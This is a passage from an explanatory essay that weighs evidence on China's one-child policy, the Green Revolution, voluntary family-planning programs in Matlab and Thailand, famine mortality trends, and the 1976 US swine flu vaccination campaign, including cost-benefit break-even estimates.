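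They also objected that most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy, and that the small generation born in the 1970s had fewer children in the 1990s because it contained fewer mothers. They added that China's economy grew much faster than those of the 16 countries, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further. They called the claim "entirely bogus" but did not offer an estimate of their own.

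### Goodkind's defense and the replies

In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, the demographer Daniel Goodkind (2017) projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed the path of the critics' 16 countries. The projected population for 2015 was 520 million larger than the actual one, and he attributed about 400 million of that difference to the one-child era. When he instead used Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, the total difference was 360 million. These population differences include the children and grandchildren that people who were never born would have had.

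Goodkind's best evidence comes from the 1990s. In 1991 the government made local officials personally responsible for birth targets, and those who missed them could lose their posts even if they did well at everything else. Fertility then fell most of the way from 2.2 to 1.5 within a few years. When it reached 1.5, China's income per person was about $2,900, less than a third of Thailand's at the same level of fertility. Wang and colleagues replied that there is no set income at which fertility reaches 1.5, since countries have reached that level at anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000 per person. Thailand's fertility also followed almost the same path as China's after the mid-1980s, without coercion.

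The figure of 400 million has a weaker basis. Wang and colleagues repeated Goodkind's calculation and found that it required fertility to jump from 2.8 births per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980 without the one-child policy. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed 4.0. Either increase would be extraordinary. At the start of the American baby boom, from 1945 to 1946, fertility rose by less than 0.5.

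Goodkind had reasons to expect some rebound. Couples wanted the children that the limits of the 1970s had denied them, and the breakup of collective farms made enforcement harder. The government had also relaxed its rules on late marriage, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. But officials seem to have relaxed those rules because they thought the one-child limit made them unnecessary, so that part of the rebound would probably not have happened without the policy. Wang and colleagues assumed a rise to between 3.0 and 3.5, kept the rest of Goodkind's method, and calculated that the policy's effect by 2015 was between 130 million and 239 million people. They did not endorse these figures either, because Goodkind had compared the one-child policy with having no limits at all, when the realistic alternative was to keep the limits of the 1970s.

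### A synthetic China and a census comparison

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to avoid having researchers choose the comparison. They used synthetic control, which finds a weighted mix of countries that resembled China before a policy began, in fertility and in features such as income, schooling and life expectancy. The mix's later fertility is then used to estimate what China's would have been without the policy. For the campaign of the 1970s, which they date from 1973, the mix was mainly India, Jordan and Thailand. They estimated that the campaign had made the population 85 million smaller by the end of the decade, with a likely range of 60 to 94 million. They found no statistically significant effect for the one-child policy, and their central estimate put China's population in 2015 about 70 million above what it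 would have been under the earlier rules.

Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, objected that South Korea made up 75% of the second mix. Its economy was growing about as fast as any in the world, so its falling birth rate is a doubtful guide to a much poorer country's. The researchers had also left out 123 countries for lack of data, and women in those countries had on average 1.1 more children than women in the countries that remained. If the policy mainly prevented a rebound in births, a comparison with countries that had never had China's earlier limits could not detect that effect. These objections make the finding of no effect much less secure, though they don't show that the effect was large.

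Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi instead compared two groups within China, the Han majority and ethnic minorities, most of whom were allowed to have two or more children. Their study, summarized in *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, used records of nearly four million women from the 1982 and 1990 censuses. Between the censuses, the share of women with at least two children fell by 28.7 percentage points. In 1990, Han women were 11 percentage points less likely to have had a second child than minority women of similar background, so Li and Shi attributed about 38% of the decline to the policy. The effect was strongest among educated women in cities and close to zero among women who could not read.

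This is better evidence that the policy prevented some births, because both groups lived through the same economic changes. But the comparison is valid only if Han and minority families would otherwise have changed at the same pace. The 38% covers only the 1980s, so it cannot be applied to the whole fall in fertility since 1970. A census also counts all the children a woman has ever had, so part of the decline it recorded began under the earlier campaign.

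| Source | Comparison | Estimated effect of the one-child policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goodkind | 16 countries, with a large jump in fertility in 1980 | About 400 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Wang and colleagues, rerunning Goodkind's method | The same countries or Vietnam, with a smaller jump | 130–239 million fewer by 2015 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | A weighted mix, mostly South Korea | No significant effect |
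| SCCEI, on Li and Shi | Ethnic minorities in China | 38% of the fertility decline in the 1980s |

Plausible estimates of the one-child policy's own effect range from close to zero to about 240 million fewer people by 2015. The census study makes zero unlikely, while the upper end assumes that fertility would have rebounded substantially without the policy. A more precise figure may be impossible. Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that the effects of population policy and social change were "totally entwined". Even the highest estimate is a small fraction of the growth that Song projected, because most of that growth would not have happened even without the policy.

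### What the policy did to people

In 1983, the harshest year, medical staff carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations and 17.8 million IUD insertions. The total was 53 million, up from 30.6 million in 1979. By Goodkind's account, surgeons sterilized nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s. These totals include voluntary procedures, but Whyte writes that many were "anything but voluntary". Forced abortions continued for decades. In 2012, photographs spread online of Feng Jianmei lying beside the fetus that officials had forced her to abort at seven months.

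Officials had already pressured women into abortions and sterilizations in the 1970s, and some of that coercion would have continued under a two-child limit. The one-child policy is therefore responsible only for the increase in coercion, which the jump in operations suggests was very large.

Families who broke the rules also faced heavy fines. In cities in the 1980s, these could reach 70% of a monthly salary, and parents risked losing their jobs. After 1991, fines in many provinces reached two or three times an average annual salary. Some parents hid their children, and others abandoned them, usually daughters. Foreign families later adopted about 120,000 children from Chinese state orphanages.

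China's sex ratio at birth rose from 107 boys per 100 girls in 1980 to nearly 117 in 2010. At the 1980 ratio, the births recorded in 2010 would have included about 9% more girls, although some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered. Many scholars blame the policy, because a couple allowed only one child had a stronger motive to abort a girl. Wang and colleagues say that areas where the government tried a two-child limit avoided the sharp rise. Goodkind questioned the link in a 2015 paper, and China's strong preference for sons was much older than the policy. The one-child limit probably made the imbalance worse, but nobody has established by how much.

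How much the policy contributed to China's aging is also disputed. According to Peking University, people aged 65 and over made up 13.5% of the population in the early 2020s, and by 2055 their share could exceed Japan's 2020 level of 28.7%, even if fertility recovers. Scientific American describes the policy as having reinforced a trend that rising incomes, education and urbanization also drove. If the policy prevented few births, it can't have caused much of the aging. Goodkind made a similar point against his critics, asking how a policy with no significant effect on births could have had so many bad consequences. His argument applies to aging, but not to forced surgery, which injured people whether or not it changed the national birth rate, or to the parents who lost their only child when it was too late to have another.

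### Why it lasted until 2015

In a public letter in September 1980, the Communist Party's Central Committee said the policy was meant to last 30 years. The end of that period, in 2010, could have served as a review point, but the policy continued. By then fertility had been below replacement level for about two decades.

The birth-planning agency had a strong interest in not acknowledging low fertility. When the 2000 census showed that fertility was very low, the agency rejected the result and warned that births could rebound. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed a way to phase the policy out, without success. Two years later the minister claimed that 400 million births had been averted, which Wang and colleagues interpret as an attempt to defend the agency. Goodkind suggests that critics might have ended the policy sooner if they had accepted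 the claim and argued that the limit had achieved its purpose. That seems doubtful, since officials were using the same number to warn of a population explosion if the limits were lifted.

In March 2013 the government merged the family planning agency with the Ministry of Health. Eight months later it announced that couples could have two children if either partner was an only child. Previously, both had to be only children (Whyte 2014, *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*). The order of events suggests that the agency's independence had been an obstacle to relaxing the policy, although concern about the shrinking workforce was also growing. In October 2015 the government announced a two-child limit for everyone, and in 2021 it raised the limit to three and then abolished the remaining restrictions.

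Births did not recover. By the end of 2024 the population had fallen for three years in a row, to 1.41 billion, according to *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang calculates that if birth and death rates stayed at their 2023 levels, China would have about 400 million people some time after 2083, far fewer than even Song's group wanted. This projection deserves the same caution as Song's 4.3 billion, because both assume that the rates of the time will hold for decades.

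## How the same famine forecasts were met with better crops and voluntary contraception

Fear of famine led to forced sterilization, but it also led plant breeders to develop wheat and rice that produced far more grain, and some programs lowered birth rates by offering voluntary contraception. The same institutions sometimes backed very different responses. The Ford Foundation helped pay for rice research in the Philippines while its representative in India designed and financed programs to limit the population. India's government released its first high-yielding wheat to farmers in the mid-1960s, around the time it began setting targets for contraception.

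### Short wheat and rice

When farmers give traditional, tall varieties of wheat or rice a lot of fertilizer, the grain grows heavy and the plants topple over. Breeders solved this by shortening the stem. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains that these "semi-dwarf" plants put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and that their stiffer straw can hold up a heavy crop. The spread of these varieties, along with the fertilizer and irrigation that raised their yields, became known as the Green Revolution.

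The wheat came from a program in Mexico that the Rockefeller Foundation, another American charity, had funded since the late 1940s. Its lead scientist, Norman Borlaug, took semi-dwarf seeds to India in 1963, and India released two varieties in 1965. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its first high-yielding rice the same year. No company owned the new varieties, and farmers could save seed and share it with neighbors. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat.

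India's government also gave farmers financial incentives to grow more. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how the government guaranteed minimum prices for grain and subsidized fertilizer and irrigation. State agencies bought grain, kept reserves and sold some of it cheaply to poor households.

India's wheat harvest grew slowly before the new seeds arrived, from 9.4 million metric tons in 1956–57 to 12.3 million in 1964–65. It then nearly doubled in six years, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Table 17*. The yields below come from the bank's *Table 21*.

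| Crop year | Wheat harvest (million tons) | Wheat yield (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 | 913 |
| 1965–66 (drought) | 10.4 | 827 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 | 1,103 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 | 1,307 |

India's wheat gains are most fairly measured from 1964–65, a record year, because measuring from the drought would credit the seeds with gains that came from the return of the rain. By 1970–71, yields had risen by 43%, and farmers were planting about 36% more land with wheat. Even in 1980–81, yields were only 79% above their 1964–65 level, so the Breakthrough Institute is too early when it writes that Indian farmers had learned to grow three times as much wheat on the same land by the time Ehrlich was appearing on American television. Between 1964–65 and 1970–71, the rice harvest grew by just 7%, and the harvest of pulses, such as lentils and chickpeas, shrank slightly. Wheat continued to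 improve for decades, and Nagarajan (2004), in *Sustaining the Green Revolution in India*, puts the harvest in 2000 at 76 million tons.

### Effects on income and infant deaths

Countries that adopted the new seeds quickly may have been developing faster anyway, so a simple comparison of incomes would mislead. Gollin and colleagues instead used the dates on which international research centers first released improved varieties of each crop, because individual developing countries had little influence over them. Improved wheat, rice and maize came first, in the 1960s. Improved sorghum and millet didn't follow until about the 1980s, largely because breeders in rich countries had done less work on those crops.

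The researchers first compared crops within each of 90 developing countries to see whether a crop's yield rose faster than other crops' yields once improved varieties of it existed. Good weather or new machinery that helped all of a country's crops could not affect the result. The researchers then used the crops each country grew before the Green Revolution to calculate how much it stood to gain, and checked whether countries with more to gain became richer.

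One study estimated that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that average income per person in the countries studied would have been 17% lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had started ten years later. The income estimate is less secure than the yield estimate because it assumes that countries that grew wheat and rice would not otherwise have pulled ahead of those that grew cassava or millet. Many of the wheat and rice growers were Asian countries that industrialized quickly. Another study with a similar approach found no gain in national income.

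Gollin and colleagues found that the new crops reduced fertility, although some people had feared that extra food would only lead to extra births. If the crops had arrived ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010. That is close to the highest plausible estimate of how much the one-child policy reduced China's population, although it is spread over many countries.

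von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied infant deaths, using surveys in which mothers in 37 countries reported the births and deaths of their children. The data covered about 600,000 children born in rural areas between 1961 and 2000. Nobody had recorded which villages used the new seeds, so the researchers predicted it by combining maps of what farmers grew in each place with national figures on how far improved varieties of each crop had spread. They then tested whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend in places where the predicted use of new seeds rose faster.

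They concluded that the seeds had reduced infant mortality by between 2.4 and 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18% to 8% over the whole period, so the seeds may account for a quarter to a half of the decline. The result held when the researchers compared siblings and when they replaced each country's adoption rates with those of its neighbors. Poorer households benefited more. In the full sample the effect was clear only for boys, and girls seemed to benefit mainly in countries where their school attendance was closer to that of boys.

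In *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, the researchers' university, UC San Diego, converts the estimate into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year by 2000. This number is rougher than the percentages because it comes from applying an average from 37 countries, most of them in Africa, to a much larger population.

### Groundwater and pesticides

The Green Revolution caused harms of its own. The Breakthrough Institute, which admires India's farm policy, acknowledges that heavy use of fertilizer and groundwater put long-term stress on the environment, and that dry and poor regions gained less. When farmers pump water faster than rain replaces it, the harm falls mostly on later farmers, so estimates of income up to 2010 would leave out much of it.

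Farmers who planted the new varieties usually used more chemicals, and many kept highly toxic pesticides at home, where people could reach them in a moment of crisis. *Suicide by pesticide ingestion in Nepal and the impact of pesticide regulation* cites an estimate of 14 million deaths from pesticide suicide since the Green Revolution. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* reports that the annual number has fallen from about 260,000 to 160,000 over roughly two decades. In 1990 a World Health Organization task force estimated that accidental poisonings killed a further 20,000 or so people a year, a figure that *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* describes as outdated.

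The new seeds were not responsible for all of the 14 million deaths, since farmers would have bought some pesticides without them. There is also little reason to assume that most of the victims would have killed themselves another way, because total suicides fell when Sri Lanka, South Korea and Bangladesh banned the most toxic pesticides. Researchers detected no loss of farm output after the bans, so governments could have had the larger harvests with far fewer deaths. The bans are a clear example of what Graham and Wiener called a risk-superior choice.

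Even at their peak, annual pesticide suicides were less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of infant deaths the new crops prevented each year. That estimate already reflects some of the harm farm chemicals did to babies, because places that planted more of the new seeds probably also used more chemicals. The crops brought these benefits whether or not mass starvation was close, so governments could justify paying for the crops without trusting the famine forecasts.

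### The Matlab villages

The best evidence on voluntary contraception comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where a research center was already recording every birth and death. In 1977 the center divided 149 villages, with about 200,000 people, into two areas of roughly equal population. In one area, health workers visited married women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives. From 1982 the center gradually added health care for mothers and children, including vaccinations. The comparison area did not get these services until about 1989, when they reached the rest of the country.

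The center assigned villages in contiguous blocks rather than at random, so that contraceptives would not spread from program villages to their neighbors. It chose the blocks so that the two areas were, on average, similar distances from transport and health facilities. Before the program began, the two areas had similar fertility and most household characteristics were similar.

*Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 women until 2012. Women aged 16 to 27 when the program started had an average of 4.95 births in the program area and 5.72 outside it, a difference of 0.67 after adjusting for differences between households. Older and younger women in the program area had about half a child fewer. *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health* (Joshi and Schultz, 2013) used village data that ended in 1996 and found a larger fall of about 17%. The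 program reduced births, but many women with access to contraception still chose to have large families.

Children gained the most from the program. *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health* (Lam 2021) reports that at ages 8 to 14, children from the program area scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests than children from the comparison area. They were also taller and had more schooling. Smaller families cannot fully explain the cognitive benefit, since it was almost twice as large for children who had received the full set of health services.

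The women gained less than many people had expected. Barham and colleagues found few differences in earnings, assets or consumption in either 1996 or 2012, although an article from the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organization, says that families in the program became wealthier. By 2012 women from the program area were in slightly worse health, and weight is one likely reason. In 1996 the program had left fewer women underweight, but diets then changed across Bangladesh, and the same extra weight made more of them overweight. Arunachalam and Naidu (2010) estimated that the program also raised the dowries that brides' families paid to grooms by at least 80%, perhaps because men expected to have fewer children and wanted compensation.

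### Thailand's rapid decline in births

Thailand's birth rate fell as fast as China's without a legal limit on children. Lam gives United Nations estimates of the total fertility rate:

| Country | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| China | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| India | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Bangladesh | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

A forecast also helped start Thailand's program, though it was about jobs, not food. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Family-Planning Efforts Succeed in Thailand*, the country's leaders took up the issue after the World Bank warned in 1957 that a high population would cause unemployment. A national program followed in 1970. Mechai Viravaidya, a former government economist, ran campaigns that made contraception a subject people could joke about.

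The program was probably only one cause of the decline. *The effects of setting up a National Family Planning Program* compared rural Thai communities and found that the share of women who had ever used contraception was about two to six percentage points higher where the program was present, depending on the women's age. That comparison would miss the effect of publicity that reached the whole country. But Miller and Babiarz, in *Family Planning Program Effects*, also found modest effects in a review of long-term studies from many countries. Among the studies that detected any effect, programs explained 4% to 20% of the fall in fertility. Thai women also had advantages that a program could not supply, including a more equal say with their husbands in decisions about children.

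### How voluntary the programs were

Officially voluntary programs have often used payments and targets, as India's did for years before the Emergency. Speed can also leave little room for choice. One Thai clinic fitted 500 IUDs in a day, a pace that makes proper advice difficult, and poor advice and follow-up had ruined India's IUD program. Dérer calls the Thai program voluntary in *Thailand's success story*, but she was writing for a group that campaigns against overpopulation and would like other countries to copy the program.

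How a program treated people who refused is a better test of whether it was voluntary than its official label. In India, people who refused could lose irrigation water or hospital care. In Matlab, many women evidently did refuse. About one in six women born between 1950 and 1961 in the program area never used a modern contraceptive, and more than half of older women never did. Women offered several methods also chose differently. In the same 1950–1961 group, 70% of women in the program area had used injections at some time, compared with 22% in the comparison area, and women in the program area were less likely to have been sterilized. The objection is therefore strong against India's program before 1975 and weak against Matlab's. Thailand had no legal limit, but local officials may still have applied pressure.

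### Famine deaths since 1870

Famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade until the 1960s. Since then they have killed about one to two million a decade, according to Our World in Data's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Its figures come from the World Peace Foundation, a research group that counts famines with at least 100,000 deaths. The foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives totals of about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Estimates for single decades are uncertain. Devereux's estimate of four to five million deaths in the 1970s would be about half the foundation's total for 1970 to 2022.

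China's famine of 1959–61 killed about 30 million people and dominates the chart. Even without it, famines in the century before 1970 killed an average of about 10 million people a decade, so the decline since then is real, and it is even larger relative to population. But new famines have not become much rarer. About five began per decade before 1950 and about four per decade since, and famines killed more than a million people between 2020 and 2023.

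Better crops explain only part of the decline in famine. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) also credits trade, better transport, less poverty, fewer wars and the spread of democracy. Many of the worst famines of the 20th century resulted from war or dictatorship, and new seeds could not have prevented those. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* cites research suggesting that the calorie supply would have fallen by 11–13% without the Green Revolution. A fall of that size could have killed people who were already hungry, but it is much smaller than the collapse Ehrlich forecast.

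### Whether the warnings produced the crops

Defenders of the forecasters can reply that the warnings spurred the research that proved the forecasts wrong. If so, the forecasters would deserve credit for the harvests. This would be a version of the preparedness paradox, in which a warning seems mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

*The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968, too late to have prompted the work on better crops. Breeders in Mexico released their first disease-resistant wheat in 1948 and began work on short stems in the mid-1950s. Donors founded the rice institute in 1960 and added centers in Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia in 1967. When the book came out, Indian farmers already had the new seeds and were bringing in the record harvest of 1967–68.

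The reply is more plausible for older and less famous warnings. Gollin and colleagues write that donors had humanitarian and strategic motives and concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis. The United States also hoped that better harvests would keep poor farmers in Asia and Latin America from joining communist revolutions. Fear of famine was therefore probably one reason donors funded the new crops, but it had also helped persuade Indian officials to set sterilization targets.

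## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

In 1976, American health officials believed they had two weeks to choose a response to a possible flu pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate nearly everyone in the country. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have given several hundred people a disease that causes paralysis.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike. Most of the sick recruits had that winter's ordinary strain, but on February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four of the men, including the one who had died. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests later showed the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than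 200 recruits. David Sencer was CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination program there.

The virus alarmed specialists because it resembled the one they believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed that a major change in the flu virus always led to a pandemic, and that such changes occurred roughly once a decade, most recently in 1957 and 1968. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the official study of the program, concluded that these theories rested on two or three pandemics. According to a historical review it cites, definite pandemics were 10 to 49 years apart.

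Some early evidence was reassuring. By March, investigators had found no human spread of swine flu elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad. The ordinary flu strain had also become dominant at Fort Dix.

### One decision in place of two

CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on March 10. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to deliver it. They did not settle whether vaccinations should then begin automatically.

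Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, wanted to stockpile the vaccine unless the virus reappeared. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million people. He asked what evidence would lead officials to switch from preparing for mass vaccination to stockpiling, and nobody answered.

CDC's staff had already rejected stockpiling the vaccine, because immunity takes about two weeks to develop after an injection and they feared that air travelers would spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Officials also imagined being accused of leaving a lifesaving vaccine in the refrigerator while people died.

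On March 13 Sencer finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the choice "go or no go". The government had two weeks to decide whether to have the vaccine made, because manufacturers grew it in fertilized eggs and needed to secure a supply. Nobody could be injected before the summer, so the decision whether to give the vaccine could wait for months. Sencer combined the two decisions in his memo and put both under the egg deadline.

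The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. On March 15, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus would kill one million Americans that year. No adviser had projected this. That many deaths would have required the virus to spread widely and be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg note that if each of these had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 2% of 2%, or one in 2,500.

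President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on March 24, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Ford asked for objections and heard none, although one scientist later regretted keeping quiet. That afternoon he asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the common suspicion that Ford was seeking votes, and his aides had warned him that the program could only hurt him politically. But one aide described Sencer's memo as "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford refused.

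Other governments did less. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, while Canada's national advisers recommended vaccination for about half the population.

### From the announcement to the halt

By June, trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many sore arms and fevers. Officials privately realized that they could not vaccinate most children that year, even though children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. Sabin joined Alexander in calling for the vaccine to be stockpiled. He wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two if the virus returned. CDC replied that a campaign would take two to three months, but its staff study assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. One state health commissioner later claimed his state could have finished in six weeks.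 The advisers voted to go ahead with mass vaccination.

Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine. CDC had foreseen part of this problem and in January, before the outbreak, had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. An official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem."

On July 19 Ford asked his assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling each week, but nobody had given Ford a numerical estimate in March that could now be lowered.

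Congress hesitated to pass a bill under which people who believed the vaccine had injured them would claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. In August, the press began reporting that members of the American Legion had died of a mysterious lung disease after a convention in Philadelphia. The CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare had revived the bill, and Ford signed it on August 12.

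Injections began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their campaigns. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the deaths. CDC then explained that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some deaths soon after vaccination were inevitable. Telling the public this beforehand would have been more useful.

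In November doctors in Minnesota began reporting a rare paralysis in vaccinated people. More reports came from Alabama and New Jersey. On December 16 the government suspended the program, and mass vaccination never resumed.

### Cases and deaths from the vaccine

The paralysis was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. This weakens muscles, sometimes including those used for breathing. About two people in 100,000 develop it each year, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*, a review of later vaccine studies.

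*Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, estimates that there was one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated in 1976. About 45 million people received the vaccine, which implies roughly 450 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg give a risk of death of one in two million, which implies about 23 deaths.

The trials could not have revealed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In a trial of 5,000 people, a risk of one in 100,000 would produce an average of 0.05 cases. Doctors had published a few reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's monitoring of side effects, expected some harm to the nervous system but did not know how often it would occur. Nobody had planned what to do if he found a rare but serious side effect and no pandemic occurred.

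The virus had stopped spreading months before the first injection, so the preparedness paradox does not apply here. Richard Krause, who headed the federal institute for infectious disease research, supported the program. His later paper, *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006), describes a calculation that each infected person would have infected only 1.1 to 1.2 others, probably too few for a major epidemic. In the terms used earlier, the forecast was unsound and the response did harm.

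### How likely a pandemic had to be

Whether vaccination was a reasonable decision depends on how likely a pandemic was, how deadly it would have been, and the cost and harm of the vaccine. The calculation below applies the general decision rule to each million people vaccinated. It assumes that everyone faces the same risk and that vaccination protects only the recipient.

For a pandemic like that of 1918, the calculation uses Mathews's figure of one million deaths. That figure is roughly double the 1918 toll, to allow for population growth, and does not account for antibiotics, which would have saved many patients. For a pandemic like that of 1968, the calculation assumes 30,000 deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg put deaths in 1957 at more than 60,000 and say that fewer people died in 1968. They also report an expert consensus that flu vaccines were 60% to 80% effective, so the calculation assumes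 that vaccination prevents 70% of deaths. Federal officials had expected 70% to 90% effectiveness, according to *Swine Influenza Program* (1977), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

In a population of 216 million, one million deaths would be about 4,630 per million people, and vaccination would prevent about 3,240 of them. The vaccine would kill 0.5 people per million and cause Guillain-Barré syndrome in about nine others. The program cost $137 million by Sencer and Millar's account, or about $3 per person vaccinated. If preventing a death is worth $1 million in 1976 money and a nonfatal case of the syndrome is a tenth as bad as a death, the program's cost equals 3 deaths per million people vaccinated and the vaccine's harm equals 1.4, for a total of 4.4.

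| | Pandemic like 1918 | Pandemic like 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed US deaths without vaccination | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Deaths prevented per million vaccinated | 3,240 | 97 |
| Break-even probability, counting only deaths | 0.015% (1 in 6,500) | 0.5% (1 in 190) |
| Break-even probability, counting all costs and harms | 0.14% (1 in 740) | 4.5% (1 in 22) |

A very small chance of another 1918 could therefore justify vaccination, while a milder pandemic had to be fairly likely to justify it. If one pandemic in 50 were as bad as 1918 and the rest resembled 1968, vaccination would break even if the chance of any pandemic were just under 3%. Most of the advisers' private estimates were at or above that level in March. Counting illness and lost work would strengthen the case for vaccination, while assuming that antibiotics would reduce deaths would weaken it. The program may also have cost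 more than $137 million. Ahart (1977) warned in *The Swine Flu Program*, testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office, that the total could far exceed the $135 million Congress had provided.

These figures compare vaccinating people with doing nothing, but the real alternative was to make the vaccine and stockpile it. Sencer expected the vaccine to cost $100 million of a $134 million budget, so stockpiling would have avoided all the harm but saved only about a quarter of the cost. If vaccinating people after a second outbreak would have given half as much protection, injecting them in October was worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic was still at least about 3%. By then the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, so the chance was probably lower.

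In October, officials did not know about the Guillain-Barré risk. Leaving that risk out lowers the break-even chance to about 1%, so a cautious official could have defended going ahead. The case against the March decision is stronger. Ordering the vaccine was reasonable, but promising to vaccinate everyone was an overcorrection, because waiting for evidence until the vaccine was ready would have had almost no downside.

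### The official study and the call for review points

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, asked for the study. Richard Neustadt was a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg was a physician. They listed seven failings:

- Specialists were too confident in theories based on little evidence.
- The program suited several people's existing ambitions, such as winning support for preventive medicine.
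- Health professionals were too eager to make their political superiors do what they thought right.
- Officials committed themselves to more than they had to decide at the time.
- They did not set out the uncertainties in a way that would help them reconsider.
- They asked too few questions about the scientific reasoning and about whether the plan would work in practice.
- They paid too little attention to the press and to the long-term credibility of institutions such as CDC.

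In *The Swine Flu Program* (1977), the General Accounting Office similarly recommended that, when scientific data are very limited, the health department set "key points at which the program should be formally reevaluated". Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the program three times, in June, July and December.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought that only the December decision might count as a proper review. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they argued that besides setting a review date, officials had to write down their assumptions before deciding and say which evidence would make them change course. For example, Ford asked at his July meeting whether anything had changed, but he had no way to tell without an earlier estimate or an agreed condition for stopping. The chapter suggests that Sencer could have made injections depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a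 given size.

### Sencer and Millar's defense

Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought the government had acted wisely. They wrote that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact, because the losses from a vaccination campaign are limited, while those from a pandemic could be vastly larger. If the virus had spread, the protection would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The break-even figures support them on this point.

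They conceded that the decision to begin injections because of Fort Dix alone deserved "serious question and debate", and that the program became harder to change or stop once it was a presidential initiative. Their account of the comparison with the 1918 pandemic is less convincing. They said that CDC deliberately played it down and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up, but the second point of Sencer's own memo mentioned the pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths.

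Neustadt and Fineberg also mention a survey of scientific opinion from early fall 1976, which found that the program would give the best value if limited to people over 25. A similar survey could have informed the March decision, but a researcher organized this one for an academic paper. They report that the scientists who took part disliked putting numbers on their judgments.

Krause was less certain than Sencer and Millar. He wrote that officials may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS a few years later, when he led the same institute. A rule of always acting early would have helped with AIDS, but officials in 1976 could not have used it to decide whether to give people the vaccine or store it.

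### Effects on trust in vaccines

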